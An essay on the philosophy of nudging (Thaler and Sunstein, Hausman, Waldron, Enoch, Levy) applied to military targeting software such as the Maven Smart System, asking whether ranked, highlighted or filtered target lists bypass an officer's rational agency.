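# Do Nudges Bypass Rational Agency? The Debate Applied to Machine-Arranged Targeting Options

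## What is a nudge, and how does software arrange targets for approval?

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people towards one of them and leaves the others open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this sense in their book *Nudge* (2008). Many policymakers embraced the idea because nudges cost little and citizens tend to accept them more readily than taxes or fines, but philosophers have argued about it ever since. The main objection is that nudges bypass people's capacity to reason instead of engaging it. Most of the examples in this debate come from civilian life, such as savings plans, canteens and organ donor registers. But armed forces now use software that searches surveillance data for possible targets, displays them on a screen and asks an officer to approve a strike. The targets on that screen are arranged, just as the food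 on a canteen counter is. How much of the debate applies to a decision to kill depends first on what counts as a nudge and on what the software does.

### Nudges and choice architecture

*The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) quotes the definition from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*. On that definition, "any aspect of the choice architecture" is a nudge if it changes what people do in a way one could foresee, forbids no option and leaves economic incentives roughly as they were. Choice architecture is how options are presented to a chooser: what she sees, in what order, with what emphasis, and what is already filled in. A canteen manager has to put the apples somewhere, and any position will affect how many people take one.

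The conditions about options and incentives exclude most of the measures that don't count as nudges. A tax on cigarettes changes behaviour predictably but is not a nudge, because it makes smoking more expensive. A ban is not a nudge because it takes the option away. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) argues against his critics that a measure imposing significant material costs on choosers may be perfectly justified but is not a nudge.

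Defaults are the most familiar kind of nudge. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, as when an employer enrols new staff in a savings plan and lets them opt out. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, suggests that defaults work because people are disposed to follow a rule of thumb of doing nothing when they cannot make an informed decision with what they know.

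Other nudges work through salience, or how much something stands out from its surroundings. Apples at eye level sell better than apples by the floor. The effects are often modest, and Schmidt and Engelen remark that a canteen that raised apple consumption by 10 per cent would count as a success. The order of candidates on a ballot paper also has a small but well-documented effect on how electorates vote, which Parmer thinks can plausibly be called a nudge. To explain a similar effect in a canteen with fruit at the entrance and cookies at the far end, he supposes that people take the first thing that is good enough and stop looking.

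Thaler and Sunstein call their political position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it allows institutions to steer people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because people stay free to choose otherwise. What is good for people is supposed to be judged by the goals they already have. A person can accept the definition of a nudge without accepting this position, and many nudges are not paternalist. For example, an opt-out donor register steers people for the benefit of strangers who need a kidney.

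Writers disagree about what counts as a nudge. Sunstein includes reminders, warnings and even satellite navigation, whereas Schmidt and Engelen leave out anything that merely gives a person information or reasons, partly because nobody finds that troubling. Writers also disagree about whether a nudge must be intentional. Engelen and the philosopher Thomas Nys, whom Parmer quotes, define nudges as changes that someone deliberately makes to influence behaviour. Parmer's own account treats a nudge as a feature of the environment, and Thaler and Sunstein's "any aspect" is just as broad, so a screen layout that no programmer thought about could still be a nudge.

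### From sensor data to an officer's screen

A decision-support system is software that processes data and gives a human decision-maker alerts, scores, rankings or recommendations. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish such software from autonomous weapons by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The same equipment can fall into either category. In manual mode, the operator of the American Patriot air-defence system decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages targets by itself.

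Procedures differ between armies and so do the programs, but the published descriptions fit a common sequence.

The software first combines satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports in one store and on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that his people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

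Next, the software flags objects using computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise things in images. They mark whatever resembles the categories they have learned, such as vehicles or ships. The argument for using machines is the quantity of images. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that by 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage, which people had been going through by eye.

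The program then filters and scores the candidates, dropping some and giving the others a number or a grade. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an early example, the American National Security Agency's Skynet. It reportedly took records from Pakistan's mobile phone network, looked for patterns of travel and contact typical of couriers for terrorist groups, and gave everyone a score, high for suspected couriers and low for ordinary civilians. These scores fed into drone strikes and other operations, though Nadibaidze and colleagues add that the scores were probably only one part of how the Americans identified targets.

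The possible targets that pass the filter appear to a person as a list or as marks on a map, in some order and with some emphasis. Blanchard and Bruun observe that when software prioritises targets, it influences which ones the user sees and which get attention. Finally, the program presents a strike on one object, perhaps with a specified aircraft, for the person to approve or reject.

Target nomination means putting an object or person forward as a candidate for attack before anyone has approved a strike. The practice is much older than the software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how American planners prepare air strikes over a 72-hour cycle. Staff spend about 24 of those hours developing, nominating and prioritising targets, and until recently they did most of that work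 in Excel and PowerPoint. A spreadsheet also puts some targets above others, and commanders have always received options that somebody had arranged. The newer systems change how much of the arranging a program does, and how fast.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American armed forces. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

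CSIS pieced together how Maven works from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. American forces in the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. Computer-vision models find possible targets in drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each. Nadibaidze and colleagues, relying on press reports, also mention blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. In the demonstrations, a user picks one of the detected targets and looks at nearby aircraft and other weapons that could reach it. An algorithm proposes and ranks these, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. For artillery, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add, Maven sends the target data and the fire order straight to the firing unit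 once a human has approved them.

On CSIS's account, the program ranks the means of attack and the user picks the target. Other reports say that AI also helps to select targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays Washington Post reporting that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the 2026 war with Iran, and an essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks describes its role in the same words. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources familiar with American operations who said that AI tools flagged potential targets for commanders. These accounts are compatible with CSIS's, since one part of a system can prioritise targets while another ranks aircraft. But anyone can watch demonstrations of the program ranking strike assets, whereas the claim that it ranks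 targets rests on journalists' sources, who have not explained how the ranking works or how it looks to the person at the screen.

Maven had about 20,000 users in 2025. By September 2026 it had over 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That month Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quoted the department's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An October agreement opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Terrill also repeats officials' claim that Maven was used to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign. Maven now combines computer vision with language models, which help analysts find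 patterns across thousands of detections and draw up courses of action. CSIS reports that the language model was Anthropic's Claude, and that after a dispute over contract terms the Pentagon took steps in 2026 to make its suppliers remove it. An officer may therefore be reading a different model's summaries of the evidence in a program that looks much the same.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee that "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Lyngaas reports. In Thaler and Sunstein's terms, this is a claim that officers keep all their options, including refusal. An arrangement must meet that condition to be a nudge and not a command. Experiments with soldiers and records of actual operations are needed to establish whether officers can refuse easily and how often they do.

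### Which steps are nudges?

Highlighting easily fits the definition of a nudge. A yellow box draws the eye but removes no options, and the officer can ignore it without effort or penalty. The blue boxes fit equally well, and they show that emphasis can also favour holding fire.

Ranking counts as a nudge as long as every option on the list stays easy to choose. The clearest public example is Maven's ranking of strike assets, which may steer an officer towards one aircraft over another but does not directly affect the decision to attack. If the software also ranks the targets, as the press reports suggest, the ranking can steer the choice of whom or what to strike.

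Preselecting an answer is a default, although a weaker one than the savings plan. An employee who never opens the letter ends up enrolled, but an officer who sees a ticked "approve" box normally still has to press something before a weapon is launched, so doing nothing means no strike. The true counterpart of automatic enrolment would be a system that attacked unless someone vetoed it within a set time, which would be very close to the Patriot's automatic mode. The difficulty of refusing matters too. The phrase "economic incentives" suits shoppers better than soldiers, who have no money at stake in the choice, and the sensible equivalent for soldiers is time, effort and trouble with superiors. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification and a telephone call, the designer has made refusing burdensome, and by Sunstein's own test the arrangement is no longer a nudge.

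The confidence score that a program shows beside a target is hard to classify. Sunstein would probably call it a nudge, because he counts providing information as nudging. Schmidt and Engelen would ask whether the score only informs the officer or also influences her in some other way, for instance because the program prints high scores in red.

Flagging adds an option. Before the software marked the vehicle, it was a few pixels in footage that nobody was watching, so no officer could have chosen to strike it or leave it alone. A nudge changes how options appear, not which options exist, so detecting the vehicle is not a nudge, but drawing a box around it is. Combining data raises a different problem. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, reports that the targeting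 database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The reporting does not show that any program chose the school. If the account is right, the commander received a false description of an option, a problem that theories about arranging accurately described options barely address.

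When the program filters out a candidate and the officer never learns of it, she cannot choose it, so the filtering fails Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge forbids no option. Yashar Saghai, whose work Parmer builds on, explicitly requires that the influence preserve the person's set of choices. The essay in War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees.

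The filter keeps from the officer any object the system has found that falls below a threshold that some person or training process set. One could fairly object that she loses nothing, because without the software she would not have known about the object either. But it is better to compare what she sees with what the system has found, because by then the option exists and a design decision keeps it from her. We would likewise judge a waiter who mentioned two dishes by the six he knew of.

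Filtering is not necessarily wrong. A filter that removes hospitals works like a very good ban. The officer can also still refuse every candidate she sees, which is the option that matters most to the people on the ground. But she can't compare those candidates with the ones the filter removed, so she may approve a poor target because she never saw a better one, or one that would have put fewer civilians at risk. The usual defence of nudges is that people remain free to choose otherwise, but that defence doesn't apply to candidates she was never shown.

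### An invented case: sixty objects

The following example of these steps is invented and does not describe Maven or any other real system. Software searches a day's surveillance data and flags 60 objects. Of these, 45 are lawful targets, meaning that the law of armed conflict permits an attack on them, and 15 are not. The program does not identify which are which, and the officer reviewing them does not know either. The program ranks all 60 and shows her the first 20, each with "approve" already selected. To reject one, she clicks to change the selection, and when she has finished she confirms the list.

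The preselected answer is a default, and the ranking is an ordering nudge. If the interface has a "next page" button, the other 40 objects are still options, and their place on the second or third page is another effect of order. If it has no such button, they are no longer options. The designer may have had no view on whether to exclude them, and may have stopped at 20 because 20 rows fit on the monitor.

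Three quarters of the flagged objects are lawful targets, so if the ranking had nothing to do with lawfulness, we would expect the 20 objects on the screen to include about 15 lawful targets and 5 objects that nobody may attack. A perfect ranking would show 20 lawful targets, and the worst possible one would show all 15 unlawful objects and only 5 lawful targets. In every case, the officer would see 20 rows, each marked "approve", and could not tell from the screen which ranking she had.

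## Why do critics say that nudges bypass rational agency?

The officer in the invented case keeps the freedom that matters to Thaler and Sunstein, at least for the 20 objects on her screen, since she can reject any of them with a click. Critics of nudging mostly grant that much. They object to the way a nudge gets people to choose, which they often describe as going around a person's reason. Critics rarely set the argument out step by step, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

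1. Nudges influence choices through fast, automatic mental processes.
2. Only slower, reflective processes respond to reasons.
3. To respect a person, one has to influence her through whatever in her responds to reasons.
4. So nudging a person fails to respect her.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that nudges work through automatic processes alone. If a default makes an employee wonder why her employer chose it, it influences her partly through reflection, and the failure of respect is at most partial.

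Premise 1 can also look safer than it is, because some critics build it into the definition of a nudge. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch defined nudges in 2010 as influences that work by using flaws in people's decision-making. Hausman (2018) repeats this definition in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*. On that definition, premise 1 is nearly trivial, but someone then has to show that a particular ranking or highlight is a nudge. On Thaler and Sunstein's broader definition, a highlight is a nudge however it works, and premise 1 becomes a claim for psychologists to test.

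### Two kinds of mental process

The first two premises rely on dual-process theory, which Hansen and Jespersen describe in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) as the psychology underlying the nudge approach. According to this theory, people think in two ways. Automatic thinking is quick and effortless. People use it to recognise faces or to brake when a child steps into the road, and they often cannot explain how they did so. Reflective thinking is slow and tiring. People use it to work through a sum or compare two pension plans line by line. They can also use it to check their automatic judgements, though often they don't.

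A well-known puzzle illustrates the two. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, and many people never check it. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents.

Much automatic thinking follows heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as always ordering the special. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who reviewed Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books in 2014, reduces nudging to an equation in which a choice architecture and a heuristic together produce an outcome. A nudger who can't change the heuristic changes the architecture instead. For example, an employee who never fills in forms gets a pension once enrolment is automatic, though her behaviour has not changed.

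None of this psychology establishes premise 2. The puzzle shows that quick answers can be wrong, but slow reasoning can go wrong too, and a driver who brakes for a child responds to a good reason in under a second. Critics need a further argument to show that automatic responses are unresponsive to reasons, and the philosopher Neil Levy denies the premise.

An argument in Bovens's *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008) would help the critic. People buying a new car will often add an expensive radio. If the dealer has none that day and offers them the same radio the day after, they would never consider spending so much. When somebody points this out, they try to correct themselves. Some decide against the radio, while others reason that if they were happy to pay on the day of purchase, they may as well pay now. Bovens thinks they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with. Similarly, a dish's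 position at the front of the line can cause a diner to choose it, though she would not endorse that position as a reason for her choice.

This is better evidence for premise 2 than speed is, because it rests on what people disown once they understand it. But it has to be collected case by case, since a diner who learns why the salad is at eye level may be glad of the placement.

### Control over one's own deliberation

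Critics who say that nudges "bypass" rational agency can mean several different things, and a nudge may be open to one complaint but not the others. Gingerich (2015) notes that some moral philosophers worry about the relationship nudges create between a government and its citizens, while others worry about what nudges do to people's capacity to deliberate. His own interest is in decisions that people must make for themselves.

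Hausman and Welch (2010), whom Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), distinguish freedom from autonomy. Freedom concerns the alternatives a person can choose, and nudges hardly affect it. Autonomy is the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. Hausman and Welch argue that pushing people towards an option by means other than rational persuasion reduces this control, so that what people do reflects the choice architect's tactics as well as their own judgement.

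Hausman later illustrated the point with two employers. The first sets up a voluntary pension plan, trains her staff to evaluate the alternatives and then requires them to choose. The second sets the default, and other features of the choice, so that her staff will contribute what she considers prudent. Neither forbids anything and both mean well, but only the second is trying to control what her staff choose.

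Hausman and Welch's more extreme example is a hypothetical television message, "Brush your teeth!", that appears too briefly for viewers to notice but, they suppose, works very well. They think it might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than a penalty for driving without a seat belt does. A driver who buckles up to avoid the penalty may resent it, but unlike the viewer, he has considered his options and chosen one.

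Thaler and Sunstein also reject subliminal messages, on the ground that nobody can monitor an influence that nobody can see. Bovens takes this to require that a watchful person be able to spot each particular nudge. Announcing the type of technique is not enough, since a government could announce that it uses subliminal images, yet nobody could detect a particular hidden image without special equipment. He does not ask for a notice beside the salads explaining why they are there, because these techniques work best "in the dark" and the notice would weaken the effect. A preselected "approve" button would meet his condition, since it is in plain view. A ranked list of targets is more doubtful, because the officer can see that there is an order but may have no means of finding out what raises a target's rank.

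Bovens also allows that some influences provide no new information but leave people fully autonomous because they make reasons more salient. For example, a picture of domestic abuse may move a violent husband to seek help. The blue boxes that Maven reportedly draws around no-strike zones seem to work in this way, because they draw attention to a fact that counts against an attack. It is harder to say the same of a colour that makes one target stand out from others that are just as lawful and important.

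It is still an open question how serious this loss of control is. Hausman and Welch accept that when framing or inertia would have shaped a choice anyway, a deliberate nudge arguably leaves the action no less the person's own. They don't object to cooling-off periods, which counter haste without favouring either option. By 2018 Hausman suspected that nudges were too weak to threaten autonomy seriously. He mentions a trial in which researchers combined reminders, social support and even money but failed to get heart patients to take their medicine. He grants that one study proves little. This one is also a poor guide to defaults, because the patients had to remember their pills every day, whereas a pre-ticked box takes effect if the person does nothing.

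This complaint is about how a person reaches her choice, regardless of who set up the influence or whether they meant well. Bovens gives the example of a dieter who puts carrots at the front of his fridge. He arranges the fridge autonomously, but when he later takes the carrots because they are at the front, he is not acting autonomously. Experiments can therefore bear directly on the complaint by showing whether people still weigh the relevant facts when the layout favours one option.

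Hausman and Welch also object to more than the process. They write that a person who calculates a nudge's effect is imposing his will on someone else, even if the nudge distorts the decision no more than chance would have.

### Someone else's use of one's choosing

Waldron objects to this relation between the two people. He says Sunstein's writing separates ordinary people, with their laziness and rules of thumb, from a "we" of law professors and behavioural economists who understand those failings and are in a position to design the choices. This reminds him of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a colonial elite knows the moral truth and gives the natives simple rules to live by.

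Waldron's deepest concern is dignity, by which he means a person's awareness of her own worth as a chooser. A nudge changes her surroundings so that her bad rule of thumb produces the right answer, instead of teaching her to give up the rule. Kant held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, and Waldron concedes that a benevolent nudger doesn't exactly do this, since he acts for her good. But the nudger does treat her choosing as a mere means, because he steers it from outside to get her what is good for her.

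In Waldron's view, people can do this to one another even with true information. He writes that between 15 and 20 per cent of long-term pack-a-day smokers die of lung cancer. Regulators say instead that smoking raises the chances of cancer, because smokers might take comfort in the 80 to 85 per cent who don't die of it. American lawmakers likewise point out that alcohol is responsible for 31 per cent of traffic deaths, but leave out that, on Waldron's numbers, there is about one death for every 11,000 drunken journeys. What the officials say is true, but they chose it for its effect on behaviour, not because it tells a driver how dangerous his next journey is. A commander who told his programmers to show only high confidence scores would be treating his officers in the same way.

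Waldron admits that objections like his can sound hysterical when applied to a single pension default that is easy to opt out of. But he does not want to live in "nudge-world", where somebody arranges almost every decision. He also thinks that nudging may be less of an affront if people can find out what the nudger is doing.

Hausman gives little weight to the charge that nudges are disrespectful. If most people are short-sighted or sensitive to framing, a policy that accounts for this singles nobody out. He compares defaults with the handrails and abrasive strips that we put on steps because people fall. The comparison suits some nudges better than others. Automatic enrolment works through the same inertia that kept people from saving, whereas a handrail does not work through people's clumsiness.

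Waldron's complaint is about a relation between two people, so it applies only when someone does the nudging. If the salads had ended up at eye level by accident, they would affect the diners just as much, but no one would be treating the diners' choosing as a tool. The process by which the salads' position affects the diners might still be objectionable in Bovens's sense.

### Manipulation

On the London School of Economics' British Politics and Policy blog, the political theorist Martin Wilkinson gives a more exact account of when a nudger wrongs someone. On his account, a manipulator must intend to control another person's beliefs or actions and must do so by some underhand method. A government that gave job-seekers bogus psychometric tests to boost their resilience would be manipulating them, because it would be deceiving them. Requiring credit card companies to state their charges clearly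 manipulates nobody, even if people then spend less.

Wilkinson thinks that manipulation is in one way worse than coercion. When a government taxes or bans something, it changes people's options, but they can still decide for themselves how to react. A manipulated person has lost control of her beliefs or actions. So a manipulative nudge can't be defended by pointing out that nobody was forced.

Wilkinson doubts that anyone can draw up a list of manipulative techniques, because the same technique can work differently on different people. His water bill in New Zealand shows how much water an average family uses. Some customers may cut their consumption simply to match the norm, but when Wilkinson saw that his household was above average, he looked for a leak in the pipes and stopped it. Similarly, some officers might treat a score beside a target as evidence to check, while others simply follow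 it.

Whether a nudge manipulates people can also depend on the nudger's intention. An official who sets up an opt-out pension may recognise that some people have good reasons not to save, and may want those people to leave. He is not trying to control anyone, so he does not manipulate anyone. An official who would impose the outcome by regulation if the nudge failed clearly is trying to control people, and he manipulates them if his method is also underhand. Wilkinson still thinks large benefits can justify a little manipulation, such as dashed lines on a road that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are. He sees no violation of autonomy if the target agrees to it. He says he would have welcomed an opt-out pension himself, having taken eight years to join a pension.

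In *Judging Nudging*, Nys and Engelen (2017) respond to the manipulation objection by arguing that nudges are not necessarily manipulative and that some manipulative nudges preserve people's autonomy. Wilkinson could accept the first point, and the second at least where the person consents. He disagrees more sharply with Klenk, who understands manipulation as negligence. On Klenk's account, people can manipulate others without trying to control them, simply by not choosing their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person.

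This disagreement has practical consequences for software. The designer in the invented case may have ended the list at 20 rows only because he ran out of space. If so, he was not trying to influence the officer, and on Wilkinson's account he did not manipulate her. On Klenk's account he may have, since he never asked whether the cut-off would help her see what counted for and against a strike. Both accounts, like Waldron's, concern how one person treats another, although Wilkinson's also sets a condition on the method.

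### Enoch on the final say and deep commitments

The philosopher David Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks we still need to explain how nudges upset autonomy when they involve no threats or deception. For example, if an employer openly makes a decent savings rate the default, Enoch thinks an employee who saves merely because of the default is not a model of autonomy. He thinks calling the nudge manipulative would not help much, because explaining how manipulation offends against autonomy is about as hard.

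He begins his explanation by dividing autonomy into *sovereignty*, which is having the final say, and *non-alienation*, which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. A person can have one without the other. For example, a man committed to a diet who gives in to a fancy dessert keeps his sovereignty, because nobody made him eat it, but he acts against what he most cares about. If his son takes the dessert away despite his protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he has lost the final say.

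A good nudge damages neither sovereignty nor non-alienation. Suppose the employee cares deeply about security in old age. If she studies the figures and picks an adequate savings rate, her choice fits her commitments *because* she was the one who made it. If her employer instead makes the same rate the default and she leaves it in place, she still has the final say, since she could have opted out, and her savings still fit her commitments. But any adequate explanation of why she saves so much must now mention the default. The nudge has broken the connection between her sovereignty and her non-alienation, and Enoch argues that full autonomy requires this connection as well as the two values.

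Enoch takes the structure from the theory of knowledge. If a skilled archer's arrow is heading wide and a gust of wind carries it into the bullseye, she has hit the target, but not because of her skill, so the shot falls short of the full achievement. Philosophers known as virtue epistemologists say the same about knowledge. If someone looks at a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago, her belief about the time is true and sensibly formed, but it is true only by luck, so she does not know what time it is. In Enoch's comparison, non-alienation corresponds to the truth of the belief, sovereignty to the sensible way of forming it, and full autonomy to knowledge.

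The "because" in Enoch's account means that the person's sovereignty has to *explain* why the choice fits her commitments. It cannot simply mean "caused by", since every choice has countless causes, including a colleague's kind word or the temperature in the canteen, and they don't all reduce autonomy. What counts as a good explanation depends on context. We usually explain a fire by the match and take the oxygen for granted, but if the fire broke out in a chamber designed to keep oxygen out, we would explain it by the leak.

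This makes the account flexible but also somewhat hard to pin down. Enoch admits that if everyone takes heavy nudging for granted, an explanation might no longer need to mention it. That could easily happen in a headquarters where software has ranked the targets for years. But it would be strange if the officers there became more autonomous just because they had stopped noticing the ranking. Enoch suspects that only some contexts should count, though he is not sure how to specify which.

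The size of the loss also varies. If hardly anyone opts out of a savings plan, the default explains nearly everything and the employees' own choices explain very little. Their choices explain much more if many people leave. Opt-out rates are therefore relevant evidence, but they describe groups and can't establish whether a particular employee would have saved the same amount without the default. Enoch suggests that even if she would have, the nudge may deprive her of an achievement that she could know to be her own. An officer who would have approved a target anyway would be in the same position.

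Enoch's complaint is about where the decision comes from, and it can apply where the others fail. Suppose a man brings up holiday plans with his wife only after a good dinner, because he knows she is more accommodating then. If she is normally too stubborn and reasons better after dinner, he is exploiting no weakness in her reasoning, but Enoch still thinks he arguably offends, to an extent, against her autonomy. A nudger's intention usually makes matters worse, because it makes the nudge stand out in any explanation of the choice. But Enoch allows that a nudge can be an unintended feature of a social structure. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Hausman and Welch, that the nudger replaces the person as the author of the action, because an action can have several authors and a structural nudge has nobody behind it.

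He argues that every effective nudge takes away some autonomy, even if the nudger announces it or it only counteracts somebody's advertising. But he does not conclude that nudging is always wrong. He thinks whether a nudge wrongs someone depends on whether the nudger owed it to her to deal with her on fully autonomous terms, which varies with their relationship.

The officer with the 60 objects could lose this connection without noticing. Suppose she is deeply committed to attacking only lawful targets, and the ranking happens to be perfect. She glances down the list and confirms it. She had the final say, and every strike fits her commitment, but the reason she approved no unlawful targets is that the ranking kept them all off her screen. Under the worst ranking, she would have approved 15 of them with the same glance and click.

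Enoch makes an exception for plain information. If somebody tells a man who keeps kosher that a dish contains bacon, the remark helps explain why he leaves it, but Enoch thinks it does not violate the man's autonomy because it informs his reasoning instead of bypassing it. Enoch concedes that this condition differs from the one in his own account. The condition is the idea behind the bypass argument, and it matters a great deal for a ranked list. A target's high place on the list may give the officer information about the target, as the remark about bacon does about the dish, or it may influence her only through its position, as food placed at eye level influences a diner.

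## How do defenders reply that nudged people still reason?

Some philosophers think a good nudge gives a person a reason, much as the remark about the bacon does, but without words. They think quick, unreflective thinking can respond to reasons too, so nudging doesn't bypass a person's reason. Others argue more modestly that people can easily decline to go along with a nudge.

### Nudges as a way of giving reasons

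Neil Levy made the boldest version of this reply in 2019. He defines a reason as a consideration that counts for or against doing or believing something. People respond to a reason appropriately when it changes their inclination to act, or their confidence in a belief, by as much as it should. A reasoning mechanism is any mental process whose function is to respond to reasons in this way. The process need not be slow or conscious, and it can fail at its function and still have it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

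Levy then argues that the processes nudges act on have this function. In his view, nudges make certain considerations salient and dispose people to give them the weight they deserve. If he is right, nudges work through people's reasoning, and a well-designed nudge gives people reasons that actually favour the option, even if they never notice. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, quotes Levy's claim that most nudges "no more bypass reasoning than do philosophical arguments".

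The reply depends mostly on the claim about function, which Levy supports by arguing that people treat defaults, highlights and orderings as implicit recommendations. Nobody calls a diner irrational for ordering the fish on a waiter's recommendation, even if she would otherwise have had the lamb. Levy thinks that an employee who keeps the default savings rate is likewise following a recommendation, since employers usually choose a default because they think it is a good one.

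Levy extends this reply even to ballot papers. Officials usually list candidates alphabetically or by lot, so being first is no reason to vote for someone. Levy accepts this, but says the process that favours the first name may still be a reasoning mechanism that happens to go wrong on ballots. Similarly, someone who believes a liar is still using her capacity to learn from what others tell her.

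Levy's medical example is more persuasive. When researchers described a patient to lung specialists, 54 per cent said they would order a CT scan. When the researchers told other specialists that a scan had already been ordered but not yet performed, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order the scan is also evidence about whether the patient needs one. This seems right, but the figures don't show that the specialists treated it as evidence, because doctors who simply disliked cancelling things could have produced the same results.

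Levy gives a similar answer to the finding that tired or distracted people rely more heavily on defaults, which looks like laziness to a critic. Levy compares it to deferring to an expert. Someone who can't assess a question properly is temporarily less expert than usual, so she should give other people's advice more weight. On this view, an officer at the end of a long shift would be right to rely more on the software's ranking, provided the ranking is better than her own tired judgement. If the ranking is worse, her tiredness will make her rely on it more and also make her less able to notice the problem.

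Bovens's example of the dish at the front of the line seemed to count against this reply, because the diner would not endorse the dish's position as a reason for choosing it. The philosopher John Doris has turned that thought into a general test. A cause of someone's behaviour defeats her agency if she would not recognise it as a reason were she aware of it. Levy objects that people's untrained opinions about their own minds may be wrong, so they should not settle whether a process responds to reasons. The test's result also depends on how someone describes the cause. A diner may reject "it was at the front" as a reason but accept "the canteen was recommending it", although both describe the same influence.

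He also cites evidence that thinking longer can make decisions worse. In one experiment, expert handball players chose worse options when they had time to reflect than when they had to answer at once. In another, people who analysed their reasons for liking various jams agreed less with expert tasters. These results undermine the idea that quick thinking is inherently unintelligent. They are weaker evidence that it is reliable in any particular setting, since expert handball players have had years of practice with immediate feedback on bad passes.

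### Are quick processes too rigid or out of date?

Levy considers two reasons for doubting that automatic processes are reasoning mechanisms. First, they are inflexible. A person who knows that a snake is made of rubber may still flinch, because her knowledge doesn't affect the process that makes her flinch. Second, they evolved for a different world. Our ancestors could not store food for long, so it made sense to eat it when they had it, but the same tendency serves people badly when they need to save for retirement.

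He begins his answer on inflexibility with reflective thinking, which he believes has no separate machinery. People reflect by repeatedly prompting their quick processes while attention makes the output of each available to the others. Nudges usually involve some of this too. An employee who reads the form on which her employer has ticked a box uses more than one process, though fewer than if she were comparing pension plans.

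Slow thinking can also be stubborn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn knows that the escaped slave Jim is a human being with the same rights as anyone else, but he can't shake off the argument that helping Jim means wronging Jim's owner. Most people can't refute a moderately clever argument against climate science, and it may still seem powerful to them even though they know its conclusion is false. They may still be perfectly rational if they recognise that the argument is misleading and set it aside. Levy says people can set a nudge aside in the same way, and points out that the order of names on a ballot matters most to voters who know little about the candidates.

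Levy concedes that evolved habits of attention are probably part of the reason people worry too much about terrorism and too little about heart disease. But reflective thinking also fails when its inputs are bad. A careful reader of false news will reach false conclusions, and people who are asked which actions are obligatory tend to overlook reasons why an action might be forbidden. Levy concludes that both kinds of thinking need better inputs. He compares refusing to nudge with refusing to tell people why some options are better than others. A company that sets a bad default undermines its customers' autonomy by giving them bad reasons, as a liar does.

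This shows that critics can't use inflexibility or bad results to distinguish automatic thinking from reasoning, because reflection can also be inflexible and produce bad results. It doesn't show that every automatic process is a reasoning mechanism. Levy allows for exceptions, such as priming, in which seeing a word or image affects what people do afterwards. He finds it hard to tell whether priming gives people evidence or merely biases them.

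### What counts as a misfire?

Parmer has some sympathy with Levy's argument but thinks it lacks an essential account of the mechanism through which nudges work. A tobacco company can make it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy has to say that the mechanism misfires in such cases, but we can't assess that claim without knowing what the mechanism is and how it normally works. Levy relies on the usual description of automatic thinking, and Parmer thinks that features such as speed and ease are at best symptoms of the underlying mechanism. He compares Levy's approach to identifying a mechanism in the brain by a raised heart rate and head-scratching.

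On a ballot, voters may be using a process for picking up recommendations, which misfires when officials order the names by lot. Or they may be using a cruder process that favours whatever comes first, in which case it is working normally. Either way, the first candidate would gain votes. If Levy can't say how to tell the two processes apart, he can credit every good choice to a reasoning mechanism and dismiss every bad one as a misfire.

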